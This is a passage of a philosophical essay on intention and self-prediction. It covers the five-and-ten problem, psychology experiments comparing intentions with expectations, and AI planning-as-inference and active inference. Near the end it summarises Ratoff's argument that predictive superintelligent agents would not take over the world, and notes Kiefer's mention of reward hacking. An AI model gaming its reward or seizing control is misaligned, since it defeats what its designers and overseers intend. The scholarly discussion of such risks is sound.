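The five-and-ten problem shows what happens if an agent ignores Ramsey's warning. It comes from agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning agents mathematically. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets whichever it takes. It has the complete code of its situation, including its own code, and it chooses by proving theorems. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "If I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

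The program takes the 5 only if it has proved that the 5 pays more. This looks safe, but a problem arises with the statement P, "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within the limit.
2. The program will then find a proof that favours the 5, so it will take the 5.
3. It will get 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
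5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can establish this by examining the code.
6. Löb's theorem says that if a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
7. So the program finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

(Löb's theorem in its usual form sets no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for programs with limited memory and time, so a generous limit doesn't prevent the problem.)

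The statement the program proved, "If I take the 10, I get 0", is true in the formal sense because the program doesn't take the 10. But the only reason the program doesn't take the 10 is that it has proved this. A forum post called *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler version, a program with the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, a program with that rule can prove that it will take the 5, and so it does. It treats the conclusion that it will do something as a reason to do it, which is the fallacy Joyce described, with proof in place of probability.

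Self-fulfilling proofs aren't always harmful. Critch uses the same theorem to show how programs that can prove things about each other may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would otherwise do better by betraying the other. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof causes trouble because it is about the program's own choice, which the program is supposed to base on what each note is worth.

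### Taking whatever it proves it won't take

A contributor to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, points out that proving that one will take the 5 isn't the same as taking it. What the program does after finding a proof depends on its rules. The usual repair, the chicken rule, uses this distinction. Before comparing payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it *won't* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

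Suppose a program with this rule could still prove "If I take the 10, I get 0". From the code it can also prove "If I take the 10, I get 10". It can't get both amounts, so together these prove that it won't take the 10. By the chicken rule, it then takes the 10. But the proof system can trace the program's steps, so it can also prove that the program *does* take the 10, which is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove that the 10 pays nothing. (The search under the chicken rule has to allow slightly longer proofs than the search for payoffs, so that the program doesn't miss the combined proof.) The program is left with the conditionals that correctly describe the notes, and it takes the 10 without ever triggering the chicken rule.

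The repair doesn't work for every problem. Suppose one action always yields 5, and another yields 10 unless the system can prove that the program won't take it, in which case it yields nothing. To prove that the second action yields 10, the system would have to prove that there is no proof that the program won't take it. If there is no limit on the length of proofs, this amounts to proving its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. So the program takes the first action, although the second would have yielded 10.

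A similar problem arises for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses agents whose estimates come from a kind of internal betting market. A trader in this market can bet that some action would turn out badly. If this bet leads the agent never to take the action, the bet is never settled, and the trader can make it again without losing money. As with Ana's bet on the train, the bet affects whether the act happens. One proposed fix is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random, to get some evidence about the actions it normally avoids. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* proposes a different design, in which the agent can never prove what it will do.

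One could blame the whole problem on the formal meaning of "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its "if" clause is false. When Ana asks what would happen if she stayed in bed, she doesn't count every answer as true just because she won't stay there. But the program's code and input already fix what it will do, and it is hard to say what would happen if the same code did something else with the same input. The repairs avoid this question by keeping the agent from ruling out an option before it has compared the options.

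This supports Levi's version of the weak thesis, on which a person who is choosing must treat each of her options as a serious possibility. If the program treats its choice as one more fact to derive, it can derive that fact before comparing its options, and then what it can prove about the rejected option is no longer a guide to that option's value. The example does not support the strong thesis, because an agent that sometimes acts at random can know the probability of each of its actions and still compare them properly.

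Anyone who assumes that the proof system of the program with the chicken rule is consistent can work out that the program will take the 10. The program can't reach this conclusion by its own search before it acts, because a proof that it will take the 10 would also show that it won't take the 5, and it would then take the 5. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even full information about a free agent, one who doesn't choose at random, won't always be enough to predict what she'll do. The program isn't an example of this, since others can predict its choice.

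## Experiments on intentions and predictions of one's own behaviour

A man trying to give up smoking can intend not to light a cigarette and still think he probably will. If intentions and self-predictions often differ like this, psychologists should be able to detect the difference by asking people about each. They have asked about both since the 1980s, mostly because they wanted to forecast behaviour from questionnaires and had to decide which question to use.

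### Asking both questions

Warshaw and Davis (1984), in *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)*, complained that their colleagues treated behavioural intention and behavioural expectation as equivalent. They open the paper with a nervous baseball batter who doesn't intend to strike out but admits that he probably will. Rhodes and Matheson (2005), in *Discrepancies in Exercise Intention and Expectation*, quote Warshaw and Davis's 1985 definitions. A behavioural intention is the degree to which a person has formed conscious plans to do or not do something, and a behavioural expectation is her estimate of how likely she is to do it. Warshaw and Davis thought that expectations should predict behaviour better than intentions, because people who estimate what they will do allow for obstacles and changes of mind. Their results supported this, though the difference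 was small.

The batter's case is no problem for cognitivists about intention, who agree that people can expect to do things they don't intend. They should worry more about the opposite case, where someone intends to do something but is less sure that she'll do it.

Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw combined the early studies in 1988. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reports that they found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.57 for self-predictions and 0.49 for intentions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that self-predictions account for about 32 per cent of the variation in behaviour and intentions for about 24 per cent. But Sheppard and his colleagues entered two groups of people from Warshaw and Davis's study 18 times, as if each entry were a new sample, which gave that study far too much influence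 on the average.

Armitage and Conner counted each group once, and in their own analysis the advantage of self-predictions disappeared. They combined each measure with perceived control (roughly, how easy people think the behaviour would be). The correlation with behaviour was then 0.57 for intentions (in 8 tests) and 0.54 for self-predictions (in 16). Adding perceived control gave intentions little help, even though it supplies information about obstacles that self-predictions are supposed to contain already. It added only 1 percentage point to the variation that intentions explained, and 2 points for self-predictions. The tests of intentions and the tests of self-predictions involved different people and different behaviours, so neither analysis shows clearly which measure forecasts better.

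Rhodes and Matheson avoided this problem by asking the same people both questions. They had 241 students rate, on seven-point scales, how strongly they planned and intended to exercise regularly over the next two weeks, and how strongly they expected to and how likely they thought it was. The two scores correlated at 0.93. Sixty-nine per cent of the students gave the same score for both, 25 per cent expected less than they intended, and 6 per cent expected more. The two scores predicted about equally well how much exercise the students reported two weeks later. Expectations were the better predictor only among students who doubted that exercising was within their control or that they would follow through, and these were also the students who expected less than they intended.

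Rhodes and Matheson measured what they call commitment to the intention by asking students how likely they were to follow through with their plans and how confident they were of fulfilling their intentions. Both questions are about expectation, so it is unsurprising that students who doubted they would follow through had lower expectations. The finding about following through therefore doesn't show that these students were less committed. The finding about control doesn't have this flaw, because for that variable they asked students what they could do if they really wanted to.

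A quarter of the students rated their expectation lower than their intention, which seems to count against identifying intention with belief. If a student's intention to exercise just is her belief that she will, she shouldn't rate the intention 6 and the belief 4. Marušić and Schwenkler could reply that she intends to exercise on the precondition that nothing prevents her, and is confident that she'll exercise if nothing prevents her. This reply fits a student who worries about a knee injury better than one who expects to stay on the sofa. The equal scores given by 69 per cent of students are weak evidence for either view, since anyone who thinks she usually does what she intends will give both the same score.

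Later work suggests that the difference between intentions and expectations matters most when self-control is hard. In *Expectations Are More Predictive of Behavior than Behavioral Intentions*, Armitage, Norman, Alganem and colleagues (2015) studied drinking in 152 people and weight loss in 141. People's expectations predicted their alcohol consumption better than their intentions did, and changes in expectations predicted weight loss better than changes in intentions did. Both comparisons controlled for people's confidence in their own abilities and their initial drinking or weight.

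### Daffodils and votes

A person's expectations may predict her behaviour better than her intentions do and still be badly wrong. People typically think they are kinder and more generous than their peers, and Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tested whether this is because they overrate themselves or underrate everyone else. About a month before a charity sold daffodils on campus, the researchers asked some 250 students whether they would buy one and how many of their peers would. After the sale, they asked the students whether they had bought one.

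The table gives the results of this study and some similar ones, as reported by Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*.

| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
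| Helping to pick it up, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People were much too optimistic about themselves but less so about others. They also knew that others help less in a group, but thought that a group would make no difference to them. In another experiment, reported on ScienceBlog (2001), students could take an onerous task themselves or leave it to someone else. Many predicted that they would take it, especially if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easier task, and they did so just as often when the girl would get the onerous one.

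These results are awkward for Ratoff's theory that people decide by predicting what they'll do from the evidence. He counts other people's conduct as part of that evidence. The students' estimates for their peers show that they had some idea of how people behave, yet they hardly applied it to themselves. They don't seem to have relied on better evidence from their own past either. According to Dunning, when students predict their own exam results, they give too much weight to the score they are aiming for, while they predict other students' results from past achievement. If Ratoff replied that people are simply bad at using evidence, he would have to explain why they use it so much better to predict what others will do.

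Velleman's theory faces a different difficulty. He answered the charge of wishful thinking by arguing that people who decide what to do can expect to do it without prior evidence, because they reliably do what they have settled on expecting. In the daffodil study, 83 per cent of students expected to buy one and 43 per cent did. Even if every buyer had expected to buy, only 52 per cent of those who expected to buy did so (43 divided by 83). The corresponding figure for voting is 68 per cent. Velleman can fairly answer that a student who ticks a box a month before the sale may not have settled on anything. The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how many students had decided to buy a daffodil.

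In one study, people were only slightly better than their peers at predicting whether they would vote. Their own predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by a peer who knew just five facts about their views of the election. If deciding to vote gave people special knowledge of what they would do, one would expect a bigger advantage.

The errors also vary between cultures. In *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) found in three studies that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously or politely they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away, and a week later were given the chance to do so. British children gave away many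 fewer than they had predicted, while Spanish children gave away about the number they had predicted. So having intentions doesn't necessarily make people overestimate themselves.

### The pull of a present intention

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed an explanation in their 2006 paper, *Self-predictions overweight the strength of current intentions*. On their account, a person who predicts whether she'll do something starts from how strongly she now intends to do it, and doesn't adjust enough for whatever might stop her.

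In *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010), Koehler and two colleagues argue that people pass up useful aids because they underestimate how much they would help. Dunning describes one of their studies, in which people could have a service that monitored their spending and sent them tips on saving. They expected it to make almost no difference to whether they kept to their own budgets, but to make others 17 per cent more likely to keep to theirs. When the researchers assigned the service at random, it made people about 11 per cent more likely to succeed.

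Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, tested whether people mispredict their own behaviour because they forget about obstacles. They found no support for this explanation or for another they tested. A statistical model that gave more weight to the obstacles people anticipated didn't improve on their own predictions. Poon and colleagues conclude that people can admit that circumstances might get in the way and still rely on their present intention as heavily as before.

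A cognitivist might have predicted this, because if Ana's intention to take the 9:10 is itself her belief that she will, her forecast should follow her intention and depend little on her record. She answers whether she will go by considering whether to go, as in the transparency argument. On this view, psychologists who say that people "overweight" their intentions have misdescribed what happens, because people don't use their intentions as evidence at all.

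But the same results could also occur because people infer what they'll do from what they intend and trust the inference too much. Sarah Paul's account requires such an inference but doesn't require people to make it well. We could tell the two explanations apart if people's forecasts changed while their intentions stayed the same. Rhodes and Matheson's study provides some evidence of this, since students who doubted their control over exercising lowered their expectations further than their intentions. Those students may still have given their intentions too much weight.

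People neglect the past in the same way when they predict how long a task will take. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. In another of their studies, people who thought aloud while making such predictions talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about how long similar work had taken them. When the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the present task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic.

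People who think aloud in this way resemble Marušić and Schwenkler's wedding guest, who considers whether to go without consulting his record. The effect of instructing people to consider past experience is harder for a cognitivist to explain. Suppose the instruction leads a student to predict that she'll take eight weeks instead of five. She may also have stopped intending to finish in five, or she may still intend to, and plan her days accordingly, while believing that she'll take eight. A researcher could find out which by asking her what she intends and what she expects, before and after the instruction.

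Some evidence also supports Velleman's claim that expectations help to make themselves true. In a 1980 study, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and 48 per cent predicted that they would. In another group, who were simply asked to do it, only 4 per cent agreed. But when the people who had made predictions later received the same request, 31 per cent agreed. Their predictions were still too high, but making them had apparently changed what people did. The effect isn't reliable, however. An earlier experiment had seemed to increase turnout by asking people to predict whether they would vote, but when Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated it with a larger sample in 2003, they found no clear increase. Even where the effect is real, it needn't come from a desire to understand oneself, because people may simply be embarrassed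 to refuse something they have said they would do.

### Whether people count the doubtful as intending

Philosophers who discuss the carbon copier and the forgetful cyclist usually rely on their own sense of whether these people intend to succeed. Surveys could test whether other speakers agree. In *Intentional Action without Knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose (2021) gave non-philosophers stories about skilled and habitual actions. In several stories, most participants judged that the agent was doing something intentionally without knowing or being aware that he was doing it. This counts against Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing intentionally. But it doesn't show that the agents *intended* to do these things if, as Bratman thinks, someone can hit a target intentionally without intending to hit it.

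The students in the exercise study give more direct evidence, since they were describing their own intentions. Fifty-nine of them rated their intention to exercise above their expectation that they would. They evidently didn't think that "I intend to" implies as much confidence as "I expect to". But a student who gives her intention a 6 and her expectation a 5 hardly doubts that she'll exercise, so many of the 59 may not share the copier's doubt. A better test would describe the copier's 30 per cent record and ask people whether he intends to make ten copies, intends to try, or hopes to. If most people chose one of the last two answers, Harman's and Velleman's view of the case would look more natural than it does now.

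### What the answers measure

All these studies depend on what people mean by their answers. In three experiments covering 16 kinds of behaviour, Davis and Warshaw (*What Do Intention Scales Measure?*, 1992) asked 203 students what they had meant by their ratings on standard intention scales. Much of the time, the students had been reporting what they expected to do. A high correlation between measures of intention and expectation may therefore show only that people answered the same question twice. Conversely, someone asked whether she expects to vote may think she is being asked whether she intends to.

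Of the 154 studies of intention that Armitage and Conner classified by type of measure, 88 mixed questions about intention with questions about desire or expectation. Armitage and Conner counted "I intend to" as a measure of intention but "I will" as a measure of self-prediction. But Marušić and Schwenkler treat "I will" as an ordinary way to express an intention. A cognitivist can therefore say that some studies meant to separate intention from prediction compared two ways of stating an intention. Opponents of cognitivism can't just insist that "I will" states a prediction, because whether it also states an intention is part of the dispute.

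Even a clear difference between two answers needn't come from two states of mind. A student may have a single view of her chances but say that she "intends" to exercise because it sounds better, or slightly understate how much she "expects" to exercise so that nobody can blame her if she doesn't. People like to make a good impression when asked about generosity and voting.

Paying people for accuracy is one way to find out whether they believe their own forecasts. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked American football fans to predict the winner of a game and promised them either $5 or $50 if they were right. Even when offered $50, fans whose own team was playing were much more likely than neutral fans to pick it, so their optimism seems to have been sincere. The method doesn't transfer easily to predictions of one's own behaviour. The fans couldn't affect the score, but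 a student who will get $50 if she correctly predicts that she'll buy a daffodil has a very good reason to buy one.

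## Machines that choose actions by predicting

Students can use their intentions to predict whether they'll exercise. Some machines have no intentions, and their designers get them to act by making them predict. Such a system predicts which action would probably have come before a good result, then takes that action. If practical reasoning is just a kind of theoretical reasoning, the system should choose well whenever it predicts well.

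### Treating success as observed

Engineers call the method planning as inference. The system treats its future success as if it had already been observed, then infers which action probably led to it, as one might infer rain from a wet street.

Write P(a) for the probability of an action and P(S) for the probability of success. P(S | a) is the probability of success given the action, and P(a | S) is the probability of the action given success. There are two ways to calculate the probability that the action and the success occur together, and they must agree:

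P(a) × P(S | a) = P(S) × P(a | S)

Dividing both sides by P(S) gives the formula, which is Bayes' rule:

P(a | S) = P(a) × P(S | a) ÷ P(S)

Suppose a commuter drives to work on 90 per cent of days (action A) and arrives on time on 20 per cent of those days. On the other 10 per cent he takes the train (action B) and arrives on time 90 per cent of the time.

| | How often he does it | How often it succeeds | Product | Share of successes |
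|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 67% |
| B: take the train | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 33% |

Over 100 days he would be on time 18 times by car and 9 times by train. If all you know about today is that he was on time, he is twice as likely to have driven as to have taken the train. That prediction is good, but a system that then took the more likely action would drive, even though the train is more than four times as likely to get him there on time.

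### Leaving out the habit

The simplest remedy is for the system to assume that the two actions were equally likely beforehand. Multiplying each action's prior by its chance of success then gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for driving and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the train, so the train scores higher. Alternatively, the system can skip the inference back to the action and compare the chance of success given each action, 0.2 against 0.9. For a single choice these remedies always agree, because equal priors don't affect which product is larger.

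The commuter drives nine days in ten, and ignoring that when inferring what he did would be a mistake, like diagnosing a rare disease because it fits the symptoms slightly better than a common one. But the fact that he usually drives is no reason for him to drive, so he should leave it out when he is choosing. This is a problem for Ratoff, who describes means-end reasoning as a search for the best explanation of something that hasn't happened yet. If the best explanation is the most probable one, the commuter should drive. If it is the one that makes the result most probable, he should take the train, but choosing explanations that way would be a fallacy in ordinary cases.

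Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assumes equal priors for simplicity and points out that a designer can build any other prior into the rewards instead. In this mathematics, then, a habit of driving has the same effect as a liking for driving. If a system's prior includes the commuter's record of driving, the system treats his having usually driven as a point in favour of driving again.

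The assumption of equal priors does not make the calculation practical. It does respect a point on which Levi and Joyce agree, that the probability of an act is no reason to do it. But the commuter's neighbour can make the same assumption, compare the same two figures and conclude that the train would be better for him, and she learns only a means-end fact. Assuming equal priors changes the question from what he did to what would work, but both questions are factual.

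The neighbour's calculation has no aim of its own and doesn't affect what anyone does. The machine's designer supplies an aim by choosing which result to treat as observed, and a mechanism carries out the resulting action. Whether that is enough for practical reasoning is a further question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the same model can also be used in reverse, to infer what rewards someone is pursuing from how she behaves. Anscombe's gardener and botanist likewise relied on the same connections for different purposes.

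Equal priors are no longer enough when a plan takes several steps. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart, and a system that predicts what winners do will usually open with one.

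If it had opened with a diamond, though, it would always have played two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did so. In effect, it predicts that its own later moves will be as careless as the other players'. Unlike Professor Procrastinate, the system has no good reason for this pessimism about itself. It should compare the chances of winning after each card if it then plays as well as it can, which are 1 for the diamond and one half for the heart.

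For reasons like this, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) conclude in *What type of inference is planning?* that planning is a distinct type of inference. A planner needs the best *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation that might come up. Some standard methods instead add up over the agent's possible actions as if they were chance events, while others look for the single most probable course of events or the best fixed list of actions. In one of their tests, an agent could give up some reward to reduce how much it needed to react to its surroundings. A method that looked for a fixed list of actions did this and earned a reward of 0.33, while their own method relied on being able to react and earned 1.

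Planning counts as inference, which might encourage a cognitivist. But it involves picking the best of the agent's own choices while averaging over everything else, and someone who only wanted to know what will happen would have no reason to treat the agent's choices differently.

### Luck and control

Many tasks have scores rather than just success or failure. Levine's method turns the score, or reward r, into a probability of success by the rule P(S | a) = exp(r), where r is never above zero. A reward of 0 counts as certain success, and a reward of −10 as almost certain failure.

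Suppose a safe action always carries a penalty of 4, while a risky one carries no penalty one time in ten and a penalty of 10 otherwise. The risky action is much worse on average, with a penalty of 9. But its probability of success is about 0.1, because the bad outcomes contribute almost nothing, while the safe action's is exp(−4), or about 0.018. With equal priors, the risky action is therefore more than five times as likely as the safe one, given success. Levine explains that conditioning on success also makes lucky outcomes more probable, as if the system had some control over chance. His remedy is to let the inference revise the probabilities of the actions but not the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The system then chooses by average penalty, with a bonus for varying its choices. This only approximates the exact inference, but it leads to more sensible choices.

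*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) raises the more basic objection that the usual method doesn't give valid probabilities for which action is best, because its "probability" that an action is optimal is just a transformed reward. Agents built this way can do badly at tasks where they first have to explore.

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applied the same idea to the kind of network used in language models. *ACT* (2023) describes how it works. The network learns from recorded sequences of situations and actions, each labelled with the total reward still to come. To use it, an operator enters the desired total, and the system takes the action the network predicts. It then lowers the target by the reward it has received and predicts the next action.

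This can go badly wrong when results depend on luck. Suppose some players in the records took a sure £5, while others made a bet that wins £10 one time in ten and loses £10 otherwise. If the operator asks for £10, the network predicts a bet, because everyone who ended up with £10 had made one. The system bets and loses £8 on average. More data won't help, since the prediction is already correct, and neither will equal priors, since the sure £5 never yields £10. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) proposes ESPER, which groups the recorded sequences and asks for a high *average* result within a group. An operator who asks for the best average then gets the sure £5. *ACT* deals with what it calls "blind optimism about the dynamics" by labelling each action with its advantage, or how much better it is than the average action in that situation.

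A predictor can also go wrong because the people in its data had information it lacks. Douglas and colleagues imagine a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. He buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always profits. A model trained only on his trades and their results learns that buying and selling both lead to profit. It then buys at random and predicts a profit. The trader's buying was evidence that the stock would rise because he bought only when he could tell it would, but the model's buying is not. An action that people in the data probably took when they succeeded may therefore not bring about success when the model takes it.

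Douglas and colleagues prove that both of their problems disappear if the model keeps learning from its own actions. In the card game, the model's chance of opening with a diamond rises from a third to a half after one round of retraining, then to two-thirds and four-fifths after the next two. The commuter can improve in the same way. If he imitates his successful days, he takes the train on a third of days and is on time on 43 per cent, up from 27. If he then imitates his successes under the new routine, he takes the train on 69 per cent of days. After a third round he takes it on 91 per cent and is on time on 84 per cent. Each round multiplies his odds of driving by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, so his old habit has less effect on what he does.

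According to Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), a single exact round of this kind can't make performance worse, though it may hardly improve it. He also warns about counting every score above some threshold as a success. With a threshold of £8 in the betting example, every success comes from a bet, so the system learns to gamble. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), Brun and Sun prove that repeated rounds lead to the best behaviour possible using only actions that the starting policy sometimes takes. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had reached a similar result for an equivalent method. If the commuter had never taken the train, he could not learn to take it by imitating his own successes, whereas someone could work out from the timetable alone that it was worth trying.

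*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the trouble with luck by assigning probabilities to whole policies according to their average results. In the betting example, the policy of betting gets almost no probability. The paper interprets the spread of probabilities as uncertainty about the agent's preferences, so a high probability for taking the sure £5 represents a strong preference for it, not a prediction that the agent will take it.

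### Preferences in the form of predictions

Active inference is a theory of the brain that engineers have also used to build artificial agents. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. If someone predicts the feel of a cup in his hand but his hand is empty, he can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by reaching for a cup. According to active inference, he moves because he predicts the sensations of moving and his muscles make the prediction true. The prediction is self-fulfilling, much like the expectations in Velleman's theory.

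The agent's preferences are also probabilities. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, so the agent in a sense expects whatever it prefers. It chooses the course of action whose predicted outcomes are closest to these expectations, though it also favours actions that would reduce its uncertainty. *The anatomy of choice* calls this treating behaviour as "a pure inference problem". Comparing predicted outcomes with preferred ones is meant to improve on simply assuming that one has succeeded. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that an agent that assumes this considers how desirable a result is but not whether it can bring the result about.

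Suppose the commuter has a prior of 95 per cent for being on time. The usual measure of the mismatch takes each outcome, multiplies its predicted probability by the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the prior, and adds up the results:

- Driving: 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.95) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.91
- Train: 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The train has the smaller mismatch, so he takes it. But his record shows that he is on time on 27 per cent of days. If he used that as his prior instead of 95 per cent, the mismatch would be about 0.01 for driving and 0.88 for the train, and he would drive, because he expects to be late. Active inference gives the right answer here only if the "expectation" of being on time ignores his record. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) mentions designs that learn their preferences from past experience, and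 an agent like that could easily keep repeating its old failures.

### Whether desire disappears or gets a new name

If the brain only tries to avoid prediction errors, it is puzzling that people don't shut themselves in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens. The standard reply is that people also expect to be fed, warm and in company, so the room would soon surprise them. Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain could carry out. A more abstract principle behind active inference might escape the problem, but only as an idealisation that is literally false of real creatures. He finds it more promising to suppose that real creatures have many kinds of motivational states, which such a principle could describe loosely.

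Andy Clark answers worries of this kind in *Beyond desire? Agency, choice, and the predictive mind* (2020). He says that desires do exist on the predictive view, as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape a person's predictions, some of which lead to action. A single construct serves as both belief and desire, and he thinks this may give a richer picture of choice than the traditional one.

The commuter's 95 per cent suggests a problem with this reduction, because a belief that he'll be on time ought to weaken as the late mornings mount up. If his "prior" stays firm and gets him to the station instead, it has the direction of fit of a desire. Clark could reply that some beliefs also resist evidence, but that is a defect in a belief, whereas the commuter's prior has to resist the evidence to make him act. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024)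 favour an account that starts from the idea that some predictions have priority over others. This gives desire a place in the theory, but we still need to explain why the prediction of being warm should have priority over the evidence of being cold, and the obvious answer is that people want to be warm.

Active inference researchers often come close to saying that a preference coded as a prediction is still a preference. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes some prior beliefs as being about outcomes that "we realistically expect (hope)" to reach, and then calls them simply "goals". *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning puts value into the probability of success, while active inference puts it into a prior over observations, and that a designer can convert one into the other. If the two are interchangeable,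 coding a preference as a prediction can't have removed it. *Active Inference* (2026) even presents the distinction between belief and desire as a merit of the approach, which has separate variables for what the agent takes the world to be like and what it would prefer to observe.

If a model has separate variables for preferences, those variables are desires under another name. Clark's claim is more ambitious and better fits older versions of the theory, in which wanting to move is just optimistically predicting that one will move. Even in those versions, something has to determine which predictions are revised to fit the evidence and which are kept despite it.

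This matters for an argument about artificial intelligence in Ratoff (2021), *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* The value-alignment problem is how to ensure that future AI systems share human values. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), a reply to Ratoff, sets out his reasoning:

1. Predictive agents learn and act by reducing their prediction errors.
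2. The record of human conduct that they would learn from is arguably mostly moral, and it contains no clear examples of anyone taking over the world.
3. An agent that learned from this record wouldn't try to take over the world either.
4. So a superintelligent agent of this kind would probably be safe.

Ratoff adds that the first superintelligent system is likely to be of this kind. Kiefer (2025) is less hopeful about artificial agents. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, he argues that only living things have motivation that arises from within, and that simulated "agents" are prone to failures such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

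Ratoff's third step requires the agent to base its expectations about its own conduct on records of human behavior. Such an agent would resemble the commuter who drives because he expects to be late, and it would copy people's failures along with their restraint. Its designers would probably want it to behave better than people have, so they would have to give it preferences that persist even when they conflict with how people have behaved. Its conduct would then depend on those preferences, and the decent behavior of most people in its data would no longer provide much reassurance.

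## Whether a predictor that knows what would succeed is reasoning practically

Designers who want a predictor to act well have to supply preferences, either in the predictor or in whatever uses its output. How much must they add to a good predictor before it reasons practically? Suppose a gardener enters a goal, such as 20 degrees by noon, into a program on a greenhouse computer, and the program works out which action would achieve it. This morning it gives the correct answer, which is to open the roof vent halfway.

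### One program in four arrangements

At its simplest, the program displays its answer on a screen and nothing more happens. Or the gardener reads the screen and turns the handle that opens the vent. Engineers could replace her with a motor that carries out whatever the program recommends. They could also give the program a model of itself, so that it predicts which setting it is about to choose, and have the motor carry out that prediction. The table applies the main theories to each arrangement. (They are theories about people, so some of the verdicts are extrapolations.)

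| | Velleman | Bratman | Anscombe | First-person requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only answers | No: the answer isn't about its own conduct | No: it has settled nothing | No: its grounds show that the answer is true, not that there is a point in acting | Not met: the answer leaves open who acts |
| A gardener acts on the answer | Only the gardener, who expects to open the vent | Only the gardener, who has a plan | Only the gardener, who can say why she is opening it | Met by the gardener |
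| The answer drives a motor | No: "this would work" doesn't make itself true | Only if the system keeps to a plan | Doubtful: the purpose may be only the engineers' | Met only in the sense that the output moves the system's own motor |
| It predicts its own outputs, which come true | Nearly: the prediction brings about what it represents | No, unless the prediction also commits it | No, if it learns what it will do as an observer would | Met if it identifies the system in its model as itself |

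The gardener may contribute very little. If she decided years ago to do whatever the screen recommends, she has nothing to work out this morning. But she made that decision, and she would depart from it if the screen recommended opening the vent in a hailstorm. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses Bratman's theory to work out who is responsible when a person and an AI system cause harm together. It stresses that plans are "not merely predictions about what an agent will do". Unlike the program's answer, the gardener's policy rules out alternatives.

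Even when a motor lets the program's output cause an action, the output doesn't count as practical reasoning on Velleman's theory, because it contains no expectation that the vent *will* open, and so no expectation that could fulfil itself. The program says only "Opening the vent halfway would bring the greenhouse to 20 degrees", which is true whether or not the vent opens. Anscombe's account is harder to apply. The vent opens in order to cool the greenhouse, and she means her question "Why?" to bring out that kind of order, but perhaps only the engineers understand the opening in that way.

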